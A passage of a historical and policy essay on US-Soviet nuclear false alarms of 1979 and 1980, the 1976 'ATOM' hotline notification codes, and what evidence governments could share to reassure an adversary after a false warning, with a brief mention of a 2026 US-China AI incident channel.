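American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. NATO was about to decide whether to put new nuclear missiles in Europe, and the Soviet news agency had just published much the same complaint. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no hidden purpose. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans wouldn't worry too if they learned of a similar Soviet alert. He also wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

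Both men may have been right, because the Soviets could have been sincerely worried and also used the worry as propaganda. The American reply followed Odom's approach. On 4 December, three weeks after the protest, a mid-level official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under "reliable control". Shulman had suggested calling the concern understandable and explaining that there had been a technical malfunction, which would have told Moscow more and done no harm. Brezhnev's complaint about the president had some basis, since Senator Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had informed Carter or Brown at the time.

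The Soviet government answered that its concern had been "profound and natural". When it asked about the alarms of June 1980, Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, assured its ambassador that human judgement was a safeguard against a false signal starting a war.

### Six codes for the hotline

In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if they found signs of interference with those systems or related communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) includes a 1976 protocol that reduced each notification to a code. The protocol seems to have stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

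| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear explosion |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
| ATOM 333 | Someone or something has interfered with warning systems or their communications |
| ATOM 444 | An unarmed missile has gone astray and may leave national territory |
| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and asks for clarification |
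| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender fears that the other side may misread its actions |

A government that received ATOM 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send any relevant information it had. The sender could use any of these codes without knowing the cause.

None of the six codes fits the false alarms of November 1979 or June 1980 well. The sensors had detected no objects, the cause was a malfunction rather than interference, and there had been no nuclear incident. ATOM 666 came closest, because American aircraft had taken off and Soviet officers might have misread the takeoffs. A seventh code for a false warning that the sender had already rejected would have been useful.

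Asking Moscow a question and getting a detailed answer would also take at least 15 minutes, plus however long Soviet leaders needed to reply. The Department of Defense estimated that a short message could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, and translating an official Soviet message had taken about ten. The codes needed no translation, but a detailed answer would. Fifteen minutes is half an ICBM's flight time and longer than many submarine-launched missiles would take to arrive. The president also had to approve each outgoing message, but neither a missile display conference nor a threat assessment conference included the president.

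A government's denial that it had launched an attack might not settle much, because it would deny a real attack too. A specific answer is more useful because officers can check it. If Moscow had reported in March 1980 that it was firing training missiles at Kamchatka, American officers could have compared that report with the missile tracks within minutes. Advance notice is better still, and under a later agreement the two countries began telling each other the planned date, launch area and impact area of their long-range missile tests.

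In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It isn't clear whether a false missile warning from a machine-learning system would count as an AI incident. If so, the two governments should agree to report such a warning before they know its cause, because nobody could establish within minutes whether the model, its data or an intruder caused it.

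### What could one side show the other?

Even before it knows what went wrong, a government can reassure an adversary by reporting that it has rejected a warning and is standing its forces down. American officials could truthfully have told Moscow this within minutes on 9 November 1979.

American officials told their allies a good deal. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram to the American mission at NATO, explained that NORAD had sent out part of a recorded test by mistake, and described how quickly commands had rejected it and which aircraft had taken off. None of this revealed what the satellites or radars could detect. The Pentagon had given the Dutch the main points on 14 November, nearly three weeks before Moscow received its reply.

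An adversary would want more than a statement, and some evidence is safer to share than the rest.

| Evidence | What it would support | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the alert and stand-down orders | The forces reacted to a warning and then stopped | How fast they react, some of which the other side can see |
| The failed part, or a copy of the false message | The error arose inside the warning system | Details of equipment and message formats |
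| The sensors' raw data | The sensors detected no missiles, or mistook something else for one | Their sensitivity and the gaps in their coverage |

The times are probably the most useful, because the other side can compare them with what its own satellites and radio receivers observed. A broken chip is harmless to show but easy to fake. Raw data would be the strongest evidence, but a government is unlikely to release them, for the same reasons it would keep a full log secret.

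A sensor error is harder to explain safely than a computer error. If the Soviet Union had told Washington in 1983 that sunlight had fooled its satellite, it would also have revealed when its officers would be most likely to doubt a real warning. Proof of spoofing would be even more sensitive, because it would show the deceiver how the victim had detected it. A government might therefore prefer to report spoofing as a malfunction, which would give its adversary reason to doubt later reports of malfunctions.
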